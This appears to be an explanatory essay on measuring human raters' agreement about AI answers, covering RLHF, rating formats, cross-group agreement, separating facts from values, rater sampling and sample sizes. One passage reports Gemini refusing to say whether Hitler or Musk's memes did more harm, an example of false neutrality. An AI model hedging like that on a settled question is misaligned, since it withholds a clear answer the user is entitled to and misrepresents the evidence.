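# Measuring Agreement Among Human Raters of AI Answers, on Facts and on Values

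## Human raters, AI answers and two kinds of agreement

Developers of AI models and researchers who study them regularly ask people, called raters, to judge the answers of language models (programs that produce text, such as the models behind ChatGPT). A rater reads a question and one or more answers, then records a judgement. Raters include paid annotators, experts in the subject of the question, and members of the public. Agreement is the degree to which raters give the same judgement of the same answer, and consensus is high agreement. The value of a consensus depends on what the raters agreed about and which raters agreed.

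Developers use ratings to evaluate models, train them, and write rules for them. For evaluation, visitors to the public website Arena compare answers from two models and pick the better one or declare a tie. For training, developers use preference data, which records which of several answers raters preferred. For rules, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank answers to value-laden questions, then revised parts of its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company also uses that document in training and evaluation, so a rating that changes a rule can indirectly affect the model.

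OpenAI hired only about 40 contractors to rate answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and OpenAI selected them with a screening test. AI models now do much of the rating because they are cheap and quick. Nobody outside the leading companies knows the exact mix of human and AI ratings, but Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that these companies still treat human preference data as an advantage over their competitors. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue for human ratings on principle, saying that where users need to agree with a model's decisions, as when it filters toxic comments, developers should train and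 test it on those users' judgements.

### From a rater's choice to a model's behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard method for turning preferences into behaviour. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions, let it write several answers to the same question, and ask raters which they prefer. With these choices they train a reward model, a second model that reads a question and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. In the version that Ouyang and colleagues used, the difference between two rewards fixes the probability that a rater will prefer one answer to the other:

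$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Without it, the model could drift towards answers that score well but that people would dislike, because the reward model only approximates human judgement.

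As Lambert points out, the preferred answer in such data is only better than the alternatives shown with it, and all the answers may be wrong. The reward model also does not take the rater's identity into account. If 70 of every 100 raters prefer A, training pushes the gap between the two rewards towards about 0.85 (the natural logarithm of 70/30), regardless of who the other 30 are.

### Forms of rating

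A rater's simplest task is to choose between two answers. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, reprint an example in which a user asks for recipes for five blue cocktails. One answer starts with the ingredients of a Blue Hawaiian, and the other starts with a remark about how much fun blue cocktails are. One rater preferred the first and another preferred the second, and neither seems to have made a mistake.

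Many developers also ask raters how strong their preference is. Some scales have an even number of positions, which leaves no room for a tie. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose among five positions, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is tiny, but if people match their own earlier choices only about two times in three, some of the disagreement between any two raters comes from their own inconsistency.

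Ranking takes more effort from each rater and yields more data. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so ranking four answers gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36. The comparisons within a ranking are not independent, though, because they all come from one person's reading of one question.

A rater can also score a single answer on a 5-point scale. On Lambert's sample scale, a 5 is correct, clear and notably helpful, a 3 is acceptable but unremarkable, and a 1 is incorrect or unhelpful. In another common design, raters respond to a statement such as "I approve of this AI response" by choosing one of five replies from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Scores show how good a rater thinks each answer is, while comparisons show only which one the rater prefers. Two raters may both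 prefer A to B, although one thinks A is excellent and the other thinks both answers are terrible. Their comparisons would agree, but their scores would differ. However, raters don't all use the numbers in the same way, so two people with the same opinion of an answer may give it different scores.

The most detailed form is the rubric, a list of written criteria against which someone scores an answer. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected criteria from the public for questions such as "would universal basic income help the us economy?" (universal basic income is a regular payment from the state to everyone, whether or not they work). Participants rated each criterion from −10 (the answer should avoid this) to 10 (the answer should do this). On average, they wanted arguments for and against, with data from real trials. They did not want the model to take a clear, one-sided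 stance or hint that poorer people are lazy. A rubric gives developers some idea of why people prefer an answer. It also adds a source of disagreement, since two people can accept the same criterion and still disagree about whether an answer meets it.

### Agreement about an issue and agreement about an answer

Raters who disagree about an issue can still agree about an AI's answer to it. Suppose one rater thinks abortion should be legal and another thinks it should not, and both read a reply that gives the best case for each side and leaves the verdict to the reader. Both may well approve of the reply because they think it treats the issue fairly, even though they still disagree about abortion.

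In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that people who disagree about a contested American issue often, but not always, agree on what makes a good answer about it. One participant read a balanced answer about school vouchers, which let parents spend public money on private schooling, and objected: "There is no place for school vouchers, period." This rater objected to the answer presenting the other side at all, so making it more balanced would not have helped.

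People who agree about an issue can also disagree about how an AI model should answer a question on it. Hitzig and colleagues included a question from an imaginary manager who considers women too emotional to lead and wants to know how to avoid hiring them without a lawsuit. One criterion called for a clear moral objection to the discrimination, and another for a neutral tone that neither scolds nor applauds. Both received positive average ratings. Two people equally opposed to sex discrimination could easily disagree about these criteria, because they concern how an AI model should speak to someone in the wrong.

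Approval of an answer is therefore poor evidence about the issue itself. If nearly everyone approves of a reply about abortion, a developer learns what people will accept from a model on that subject, but not whether abortion should be legal. Questions of fact need separate treatment because their answers are true or false whatever the raters think.

### Pooled and cross-group agreement

It also matters whose approval is counted. Suppose 100 people rate two answers to a question about abortion, approving or disapproving of each. The 75 people in group P take one side of the issue, and the 25 in group Q take the other.

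| | Group P (75 raters) | Group Q (25 raters) | All 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 66 approve (88%) | 4 approve (16%) | 70% |
| Answer 2 | 49 approve (65%) | 16 approve (64%) | 65% |

Pooled agreement is calculated over all raters, regardless of group. Answer 1 does better on this measure, with 70% approval. Cross-group agreement is approval of the same answer within each of several groups that hold opposing views. Answer 2 does far better on this measure, because most of group P and most of group Q approve of it, while 21 of the 25 people in group Q disapprove of answer 1.

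The pooled figure also depends on how many raters are recruited from each group. If the researchers had hired equal numbers from the two groups, and each group had judged as before, approval of answer 1 would have dropped to 52% and approval of answer 2 would have stayed at about 65%. Answer 2 would then have replaced answer 1 as the better answer by pooled agreement.

Real projects face the same difficulty. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors' average preference may be the wrong target where contractors disagree, and suggested that when a text particularly affects a minority, raters from that minority might deserve more weight. But to save money, they had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so their data could rarely show disagreement between individuals, let alone between groups. Hitzig and colleagues shortened their long lists of criteria into rubrics by keeping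 those with the highest average ratings that were compatible with each other. They warn that the resulting rubrics often reflect the dominant views among their participants.

Cross-group agreement has drawbacks too. In the table, the 25 members of group Q count for as much as the 75 members of group P, which a developer may think unfair. Someone must also decide which groups to compare, and a few people can change a small group's percentage a lot. A company that wants to satisfy as many customers as possible has some reason to prefer the pooled figure, but 70% approval that comes almost entirely from one side of a dispute is of little use to a company that wants both sides to trust its model.

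### From error to information

For a long time, annotation researchers would have regarded group Q's dissent as a defect in the data. Xu and colleagues trace this attitude to the early decades of language processing, when experts labelled text for tasks that supposedly had one correct answer. When annotators disagreed, researchers kept the majority's label, had the annotators discuss the item until they agreed, or discarded difficult items. High agreement did not guarantee sensible labels. Kraus and Kroll recall a project that sorted television programmes by violence, using rules strict enough to produce high agreement, and put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series. Disagreement became harder to dismiss as annotation moved to large online crowds and to subjects such as hate speech. It also appeared in apparently objective tasks. When 100 annotators considered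 whether "advances in electronics come in waves" follows from a sentence saying that technological advances generally do, 82 answered that it does, 17 that the matter was open, and one that the sentences conflict. They disagreed because they understood the words differently. In 2022 Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for genuine disagreement of this kind, which remains after mistakes and misreadings are removed.

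Researchers have since begun to use some of this variation to learn about raters and the questions they face. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cautions that working conditions may shift raters' judgements systematically, so a pattern in the disagreement need not reflect a difference in values. Xu and colleagues go further than most and argue that developers should preserve human label variation for its own sake, as an expression of the plurality of human values. This is a moral position, and they offer no new experiment for it, but they cite figures that count against the older view. In two public preference datasets with several raters per item, raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Most major public datasets nonetheless keep only one label per comparison, so nobody can tell afterwards whether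 the people who would have chosen differently belonged to the same group.

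## Sorting questions into facts, values and tastes

Disagreement among raters means different things on different types of question, so a developer who knew every rater's group would still have to guess how to interpret it. If raters split 60 to 40 over whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, many of them are wrong. It would be rash to call either side wrong if they split the same way over the death penalty. If they split over whether an answer should use bullet points, neither side is wrong, because the question is a matter of taste.

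### Four types of question

A matter of fact is a question whose answer is true or false whatever the raters think. A question can be a matter of fact even if nobody will ever know the answer, such as how many fish were in the Atlantic at noon yesterday. Predictions are matters of fact too, since events will prove them right or wrong.

A value question is about what is good, right or worth pursuing, and informed people may still differ on it. Two people can know all the facts about deterrence, costs and wrongful convictions and still disagree about the death penalty. This definition leaves open whether value questions have right answers, which philosophers still dispute. A developer can sort questions without settling that dispute, because it is enough for sorting that information alone does not produce agreement.

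Matters of taste are questions of personal liking, such as the length or tone of an answer, on which people need not agree. As with value questions, evidence does not settle them, but people treat those who disagree differently. Opponents of the death penalty usually think its supporters ought to change their minds, whereas people who like short answers rarely think everyone else should like them too.

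A mixed question depends on both facts and values. Most policy questions are mixed, and so are many personal ones. Whether to accept a job in another city depends on the rent there and on what the person wants from life.

Some evaluations are hardly contested. In February 2024 someone asked Google's model Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and Gemini replied that both were bad and that individuals must decide for themselves. The essay *AI’s Political Architecture* gives this as an example of neutrality at all costs. The question asks for an evaluation, but almost nobody who knows the history would hesitate over the answer. A developer should therefore check that informed people disagree on an evaluative question before treating it as one that calls for neutrality.

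### The sorting procedure

1. Ask what would settle the dispute. Imagine two raters who disagree, and give them every measurement, trial and record they could wish for. If this evidence would show one of them to be wrong, they disagree about a matter of fact. If both could accept all of it and go on disagreeing, they disagree about a value or a taste.
2. Split a mixed question into parts. Wherever evidence would settle some of the dispute, write that piece down as a question of its own.
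3. Label each part as a matter of fact, a value question or a matter of taste. "Unclear" is also an acceptable label, and a better one than a guess.

The test concerns what the evidence would show, which may differ from what it would persuade people to believe. Temperature is still a factual question even if a rater rejects every thermometer reading. The test is also a thought experiment, because nobody ever has all the evidence. Whoever sorts the questions has to estimate what all the evidence would settle, and may get this wrong.

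### Three worked examples

"Is climate change occurring?" is a question of fact because it can be answered with evidence such as temperature records, ice cores and sea levels, without reference to anyone's preferences. It remains a question of fact even though Americans divide over it along political lines. Small changes in wording can change a question's type. "Do humans cause most of it?" is still a question of fact, but "Is it dangerous enough to justify higher fuel prices?" mixes fact and value.

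Stray and colleagues use two questions, whether climate change exists and "Do you favour carbon taxes?", to explain how they chose issues for their study of political neutrality. They wanted disputes driven by values, so carbon taxes qualified and the existence of climate change did not. The carbon tax question also involves facts, such as how far a given tax would cut emissions and which households would pay most. But suppose two raters agree that a tax would cut emissions by 10% and cost the average household $300 a year. Further study of carbon taxes would not settle any remaining disagreement if one rater cares more about people not yet born and the other about families who already struggle with their bills.

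"Would universal basic income help the US economy?" sounds like a matter of fact, since it asks what a policy would do. It contains at least three empirical claims:

- Work incentives: would people work less if they received a regular payment, and by how much? A trial can pay a few thousand people and count their hours, although people who know that the payments will stop may not behave as they would under a permanent scheme.
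- Prices: would the extra spending push up rents and other prices? A small trial can hardly show this, because a few thousand people do not move a national market. Economists have to rely on models, and the answer also depends on how the government raises the money.
- Poverty: how many people would the payment lift out of poverty? This is a matter of fact once everyone uses the same poverty line.

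The word "help" contains the value question, namely how much each of these effects counts. A simple sum makes this visible. Let *e* be an effect, scored from −10 for a very bad one to 10 for a very good one, and let *w* be the weight that a rater puts on it:

$$V = w_{\text{work}}\,e_{\text{work}} + w_{\text{prices}}\,e_{\text{prices}} + w_{\text{poverty}}\,e_{\text{poverty}}$$

A rater with a positive V thinks that basic income would help, and one with a negative V thinks that it would do harm. Here are three imaginary raters:

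| | Work: effect (weight) | Prices: effect (weight) | Poverty: effect (weight) | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | −4 (0.5) | −2 (0.3) | +6 (0.2) | −1.4 |
| Rater B | −4 (0.2) | −2 (0.2) | +6 (0.6) | +2.4 |
| Rater C | −1 (0.5) | −2 (0.3) | +6 (0.2) | +0.1 |

Raters A and B expect the same effects but reach opposite answers, so better evidence would not reconcile them. Raters A and C have the same priorities and disagree only about how many people would stop working, which a good study could settle. Someone who saw only their verdicts (no, yes, yes) would group B and C together.

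The sum is cruder than real judgement. Scoring a fall in working hours and a rise in prices on one scale already takes a value judgement, so values affect the scores for the effects as well as the weights. Raters may also have different schemes in mind, with one imagining $100 a month and another $2,000. A more exact question would remove this misreading.

### Hard cases

Economists disagree about what a national basic income would do to prices, but that does not make it a value question. If they disagree because the evidence is thin, the right label is "matter of fact, unsettled". But they may instead want different things, as when two economists forecast the same effects and recommend opposite policies. Asking experts for forecasts instead of recommendations helps to tell these situations apart, although an expert's hopes can influence a forecast too.

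*AI’s Political Architecture* recommends that the model treat mixed evidence and competing values the same way, by laying out the trade-offs and the main perspectives and being open about uncertainty. But it would be a mistake to merge questions of evidence and questions of value completely.

When the evidence on a factual question is thin, a model can still give a best estimate and state how sure it is, but there is nothing to estimate in a choice between competing values. The essay's author admits that it is "enormously difficult" to decide which questions are empirical and when the evidence has settled them, and asks developers to publish how they decide.

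Loaded terms cause a different problem because they can combine questions of fact and value. Whether an answer is "harmful", for example, depends on a prediction (how likely it is that someone will get hurt, and how badly) and on a standard for how much risk is too much. Two raters may make the same prediction but apply different standards. It usually helps to replace the word with what each rater means by it, then sort the resulting questions into facts, values and tastes.

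"Biased" is harder, because bias is a departure from a baseline, and people dispute the baseline. *AI's Political Architecture* avoids the problem by asking about perceptions. A representative sample of Americans read models' answers to contentious political questions and judged whether each was slanted and in which direction. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, though Democrats also saw it in three of the five models. People may never agree on whether an answer is slanted, but how slanted Republicans find it is a fact that a survey can measure. However, the result depends on the readers as much as on the answer.

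People sometimes disagree about whether a question is factual at all. Take "is a fetus a person?" One rater thinks biology settles it, and another thinks it is about who deserves protection. It helps somewhat to separate the factual question of when a heartbeat or a capacity for pain develops from the value question of which of these, if any, gives a right to life. But a rater who believes that personhood is simply a fact will reject this split. The label matters because it determines whether dissenters are treated as people who made an error or as a group with a different view. A developer who has to choose should at least have people from both sides sort the question, and should record that they disagreed.

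### Asking about features and asking about rules

The procedure assumes that people can split a judgement into parts and then recombine them. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) gives some reason to doubt this. The study used four invented codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a pet code for an apartment building, and guidelines for comments on an online forum. Each code ruled out three features. For instance, a dog broke the pet code if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.

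Some participants looked at an item and said whether each of the three features was present. They never saw the rule, which the researchers applied afterwards, counting a violation whenever a participant reported at least one feature. Other participants read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their verdict. Each setting had 2,000 items, and 20 people judged each item under each condition. The researchers recruited 3,373 participants in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

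In all four settings, the questions about features produced more violations than the direct question about the rule, although logically both methods should produce the same verdicts. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups gave significantly different verdicts on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals. Among meals where at least 20% of the people asked about features dissented, the figure was 63%.

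Some of the gap could come from errors adding up across features. If people wrongly report each feature 5% of the time, independently, about 14% of items that comply with a three-feature rule will be counted as violations (1 − 0.95³). This cannot explain the whole gap, because participants who had read the rule also reported the individual features less often in 11 of 12 cases. The gap also remained when the researchers told the people judging features what the judgement was for, such as deciding whether clothes would suit an office. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the reasons before the verdict.

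Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their verdict could hurt someone. Calling a medium-sized dog large is a small descriptive mistake, but calling it a violation might lead to its owner losing their home. The researchers do not think either group was wrong, and they leave open which method is correct when the facts are ambiguous.

The choice of labeling method also affected models trained on the labels. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels, then tested them against people's direct verdicts. Models trained on the feature labels were less accurate and predicted too many violations. Accuracy fell about as much as it does from corrupting 20 to 40% of the labels or throwing away 50 to 95% of the data.

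Participants in these experiments didn't rate AI answers. The researchers also picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary material. Participants applied rules that someone else had written, and nobody asked them whether the rules were good. Still, a developer who wants to know whether people think an answer breaks a rule against insults should ask them that directly, because counting the answers in which they notice an insult will probably overstate how many they think break the rule. Splitting a question is still useful for finding out what raters disagree about, but it is a poor way to calculate how they would answer the whole question.

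### How people sort questions themselves

People, including the raters a developer might leave the sorting to, are not especially good at telling factual statements from opinions. For *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News*, the Pew Research Center (2018) showed 5,035 American adults five factual statements and five opinions. A statement counted as factual if evidence could prove or disprove it, even if it was false. Only 26% of the participants classified all five factual statements correctly, and 35% classified all five opinions correctly. Democrats and Republicans both tended to call a statement factual when it suited their side. For example, 89% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans recognised "President Barack Obama was born in the United States" as a factual statement.

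Psychologists have also asked whether people think only one side of a moral dispute can be right. Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The Psychology of Meta-Ethics*, gave participants statements about facts, morals, social conventions and tastes, then told them that another person disagreed. They could answer that the other person was mistaken, or that perhaps neither of them was. Participants treated moral statements almost like factual ones and much less like tastes, but their answers varied widely between moral issues. Most thought that someone who saw nothing wrong with shooting into a crowded street was mistaken, while far fewer thought so about someone who disagreed with them on abortion.

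Heiphetz and Young (2017), in *Can Only One Person Be Right?*, found a similar pattern in children and adults, who were more likely to insist on a single right answer when a moral belief was widely shared than when it was controversial. This is a problem for developers who want to use raters' own labels to interpret their agreement. If people call a moral claim objective partly because everyone around them accepts it, their labels already reflect that agreement, and a group of like-minded raters could easily mistake its shared values for facts.

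### Where current rules draw the line

The US order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful when users want factual information and to be ideologically neutral. Neutrality here means that developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into the models' answers. Yet the order itself calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma, a description many people would dispute. *AI's Political Architecture* criticises the administration's effort for giving no guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget instructed agencies to write both requirements into their contracts and obtain documentation from the companies. Agencies and companies still have to work out which questions are factual.

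The constitution Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026 comes closer to a test. By default, Claude should keep its opinions on hot-button issues to itself, mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is truly ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, as in the constitution's easy example of the shape of the Earth, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people will not like it.

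OpenAI's distinction depends on how easily a user can change the model's behaviour. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model may adjust its tone or style to hints in the conversation, which amounts to treating tone and style as matters of taste. Only an explicit instruction, however, can override truthfulness and objectivity. A student can therefore ask for the best speech in favour of a flat Earth, but the model should not start endorsing the idea because the student seems to believe it. On ethics, OpenAI writes that there is often "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree", and that greater intelligence alone would not settle which trade-offs a model should make.

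OpenAI has since moved further in the same direction. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. This matters for sorting because a value question can contain a factual claim, as in "why should we keep a tax that has never reduced emissions?" On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a larger revision that dropped most of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that style should follow each user's language, culture and preferences. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that objectivity remains a firmer default. Users may ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer one from what it thinks they want to hear.

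*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a new example in which a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on federal agencies. The good answer states what the decision does, then reports what supporters and critics think of it. The bad answer complains about the court's conservative majority. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples are too easy to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This one contains a difficult case that it doesn't address. The good answer lists, among the critics' views, the claim that the decision will lead to more litigation over agency rules, which is a prediction that court records will eventually confirm or refute.

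## Choosing the raters and the question they answer

Once a developer has sorted its questions into facts, values and tastes, it has to decide who will rate the answers and what to ask those raters. Mistakes at this stage are hard to fix later, because no calculation can recover the opinions of people the developer didn't recruit, or doubts that the rating form gave raters no way to express.

### Whom to ask

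The more a task depends on personal belief, the more the choice of raters matters. Kraus and Kroll expect nearly everyone to classify "Easter is a Christian holiday" as a statement of fact. But they expect raters to disagree about whether "Bless them!", said of men in misery, counts as religious opinion, depending partly on where the raters live and who they are.

To rate factual answers, raters must know the facts or be able to check them. Rating an answer about a drug dose takes a pharmacist, and a large group of laypeople can't replace one. Expertise helps less with questions of value. A doctor can estimate how many months a treatment will add to a patient's life, but has no special knowledge of whether those months are worth the pain. When a question involves both facts and values, a developer can ask experts to check the factual claims and other people to judge the rest.

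Those other people may be the model's users or a sample of the public. A company that wants satisfied customers would naturally choose users, but a model's answers also affect people who never use it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) advises researchers to decide first whom their data should represent. Its example is a project that asked women journalists to label harassment aimed at them. The paper also cites evidence that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic, so a filter trained on their labels could silence people who were never consulted. Deciding whom the data should represent doesn't settle whether any pool of raters has the standing to decide for everyone else.

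A developer who wants to compare opposing groups should usually set quotas, which fix in advance how many raters to recruit from each. Suppose the public is split 75 to 25 between groups P and Q, like the 100 raters in the earlier table. If about half of the 25 raters from group Q approve of an answer, the margin of error on that figure is roughly 20 percentage points (at the usual 95% level). With 50 raters from each group, it falls to 14 points.

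Weighting corrects the distortion that equal quotas cause in the pooled figure. The developer multiplies each judgement by

$$w = \frac{\text{group's share of the public}}{\text{group's share of the sample}}$$

which gives 1.5 for each member of group P and 0.5 for each member of group Q. Unequal weights cost some precision, and the 100 raters now give a pooled figure about as precise as 80 equally weighted ones would. Large weights are riskier. If only two of 100 raters come from a group that makes up a fifth of the public, each of them has to count as ten people, and one careless rater can shift the result by several points.

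Researchers often balance their samples by age, gender or country, which are easy to check. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes D3code, a dataset on offensive language in which 4,309 raters from 21 countries, balanced by gender and age, labelled 4,554 items. But balancing these traits doesn't guarantee the right mix of opinions, so for a study of answers about abortion, it is safer to set quotas by position on abortion.

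Quotas and weights also cannot make up for everyone who is missing. Many researchers recruit from opt-in panels, whose members have signed up for paid online tasks. These panels leave out people without internet access and most people without the time or interest for such work. A researcher can give the panel's few 70-year-olds more weight, but that helps only if they judge answers as other 70-year-olds would, which is doubtful because they chose to rate text online for pay. A random sample from a register of addresses reduces the problem, but it costs more, and many of those selected will refuse.

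Language requirements exclude people in a similar way. A study conducted in English across ten countries includes only the English speakers in each, who in many places are younger and better educated than the rest of the population. Translation lets others take part, but raters then read slightly different answers, so a difference between countries may come from the translation.

### How many items and how many raters

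Ratings cost money, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between covering more items and having more people rate each one. An item here is a question with the answer or answers to be judged. According to Korn and Welty of Google Research, most researchers settle for one to five raters per item.

They and two colleagues from the Rochester Institute of Technology tested in a simulation whether that is enough. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) based its simulator on real datasets, including 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity and 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety. The simulator generated human ratings and the outputs of two models, one of them deliberately made worse. The researchers tried budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item, and checked whether a standard statistical test would detect the difference between the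 models.

The best design depended on how they scored the models. Accuracy is the share of items on which a model matches the most common human label. Total variation compares the model's whole spread of labels with the human spread:

$$TV = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Here *p* is the share of human raters who choose label *i*, and *q* is the share of the model's outputs with that label. If 60% of people call a comment toxic and the model does so 90% of the time, the model matches the majority and is correct by the accuracy measure. But the total variation is 0.3, where 0 is a perfect match.

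For accuracy, many items with few raters each generally worked better. On the toxicity data, the smallest number of ratings needed to detect the difference was 2,500, with one rater per item. In another simulation with the same number of ratings, the better model scored higher in 86% of runs when 2,500 items had one rating each, but in only 23% when ten items had 250 ratings each. A majority label gives one piece of information per item, however many people rate it. With more ratings per item, both models also match the majority more often, so the gap between them narrows, and over ten items they will often tie.

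Using more raters per item worked better when the metric was total variation, because a single rating contains no information about the spread of opinion. On the toxicity data, 1,000 ratings with 120 raters per item were enough to detect the difference. From results like these, Korn and Welty conclude that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than 10 raters per item, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough.

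A developer with 1,000 ratings to spend could have one person rate each of 1,000 answers, or have 20 people rate each of 50. Suppose that raters approve of 60% of answers on average, that approval varies between answers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and that every rating comes from a different person. With N items and K raters per item, the standard error of average approval is then

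$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.04}{N} + \frac{0.20}{NK}}$$

The first term comes from differences between answers, and the second from differences between the people who judge the same answer. The margin of error is about twice the standard error.

| | 1,000 answers, 1 rater each | 50 answers, 20 raters each |
|---|---|---|
| Average approval of all answers | ±3 points | ±6 points |
| Approval of one particular answer | No useful estimate | about ±21 points |

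The first design gives a better estimate of how well a model does overall. Only the second can distinguish, roughly, between an answer that nearly everyone accepts and one that divides people. But it has too few raters to study cross-group agreement on single answers. If five of the 20 raters belong to group Q, the margin of error for that group is about 43 points. Röttger and colleagues compare this kind of rating to a survey and think it takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item to capture a representative spread of opinion. They mention one study in which 641 people rated the toxicity of only 15 examples.

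There are reasons not to apply the Google figures directly to other studies. With 120 raters per item, 1,000 ratings cover only eight comments. That may be enough to reveal a difference between two simulated models, but it is far too few to represent everything people ask a chatbot. The best number of raters per item also depends on the goal. When the goal was to estimate the difference as precisely as possible, five raters per item worked best, with the same toxicity data, total of 1,000 ratings and measure (total variation). The researchers also did not test their designs on newly collected ratings, because their budget did not allow it.

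The closer two models are in quality, the more ratings it takes to tell them apart. In a simulation in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), a comparison based on average error needed at least 25 raters for each of 1,000 items. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests whether a language model can stand in for human annotators, needed far fewer ratings. Across 20 datasets, models that passed with 300 items had usually already passed with about 100, and three annotations per item gave stable results, although more may help where people often disagree.

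The table assumes that each rating comes from a different person, which is rarely realistic because most raters judge many items. If one strict person rates all 50 answers, their strictness affects all 50 ratings. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) warns that ignoring this in the calculations makes a difference between two models look considerably more certain than it is. A developer should therefore count the people as well as the ratings, and give each rater an anonymous identifier.

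### Asking for a view or imposing a standard

Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive instructions, which invite raters to give their own view, from prescriptive instructions, which ask them to apply a standard that someone else has written. The researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question as the second group, but with only a short definition of hate speech.

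| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Members of the control group agreed with each other no more than the people who gave their own opinions did, and they tended to disagree about the same posts. They had apparently fallen back on their own views, so a definition alone is not enough to make raters apply the same standard.

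The guidelines raised agreement about how to apply a standard, but the experiment does not show that anyone came to agree with the standard itself. Likewise, if raters agree that an AI answer "presents two opposing positions and endorses neither", the developer knows that the answer follows the rule, but has to ask people for their own views to find out whether they want answers of this kind. High agreement can also mean that all the raters misunderstood an instruction in the same way, as Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement*.

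A social media company that must enforce one policy needs the prescriptive style. If raters disagree, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need revising. Revising them is laborious; Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages in 2021. When raters give their own views, disagreement is harder to interpret because it may reflect different values or a mistake.

Röttger and colleagues think the worst option is to leave open whether raters should give their own opinions or apply one standard, because the data then won't reliably show either the range of opinions or the standard. The instruction "Choose the better answer" leaves this open, so some raters will choose the answer they like and others the one they think the company wants.

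Whichever style a developer chooses, Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds, short tasks and a small pilot study. If raters disagree in the pilot, the developer can ask them why and correct the wording before spending the whole budget. In a descriptive task, it seems wise to train raters only in how to use the form, because if a trainer explains what a good answer looks like, their ratings will reflect the trainer's opinion.

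### One choice or every defensible choice

Most rating forms ask for a single choice, even when a rater thinks more than one would be reasonable. For example, a comment may be toxic if the writer meant it seriously and harmless if it was a joke. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where one rater sees several defensible ratings, as distinct from human label variation, which occurs between raters.

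The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, compared forced choice with a form on which raters mark every option that could reasonably apply. They prove that forced choice can lose information for good. Here is an illustration with 100 imaginary raters for each of two comments:

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Either is reasonable | Forced choice |
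|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40 toxic, 60 not |
| Comment 2 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 40 toxic, 60 not |

When the 60 undecided raters of comment 2 have to choose, they split evenly, so the two comments get identical results. But 70 raters would accept the label "toxic" for comment 2, compared with 40 for comment 1. A cautious moderator who wants to remove whatever most people could reasonably call toxic would remove only comment 2, but couldn't tell the two comments apart from the forced choices alone.

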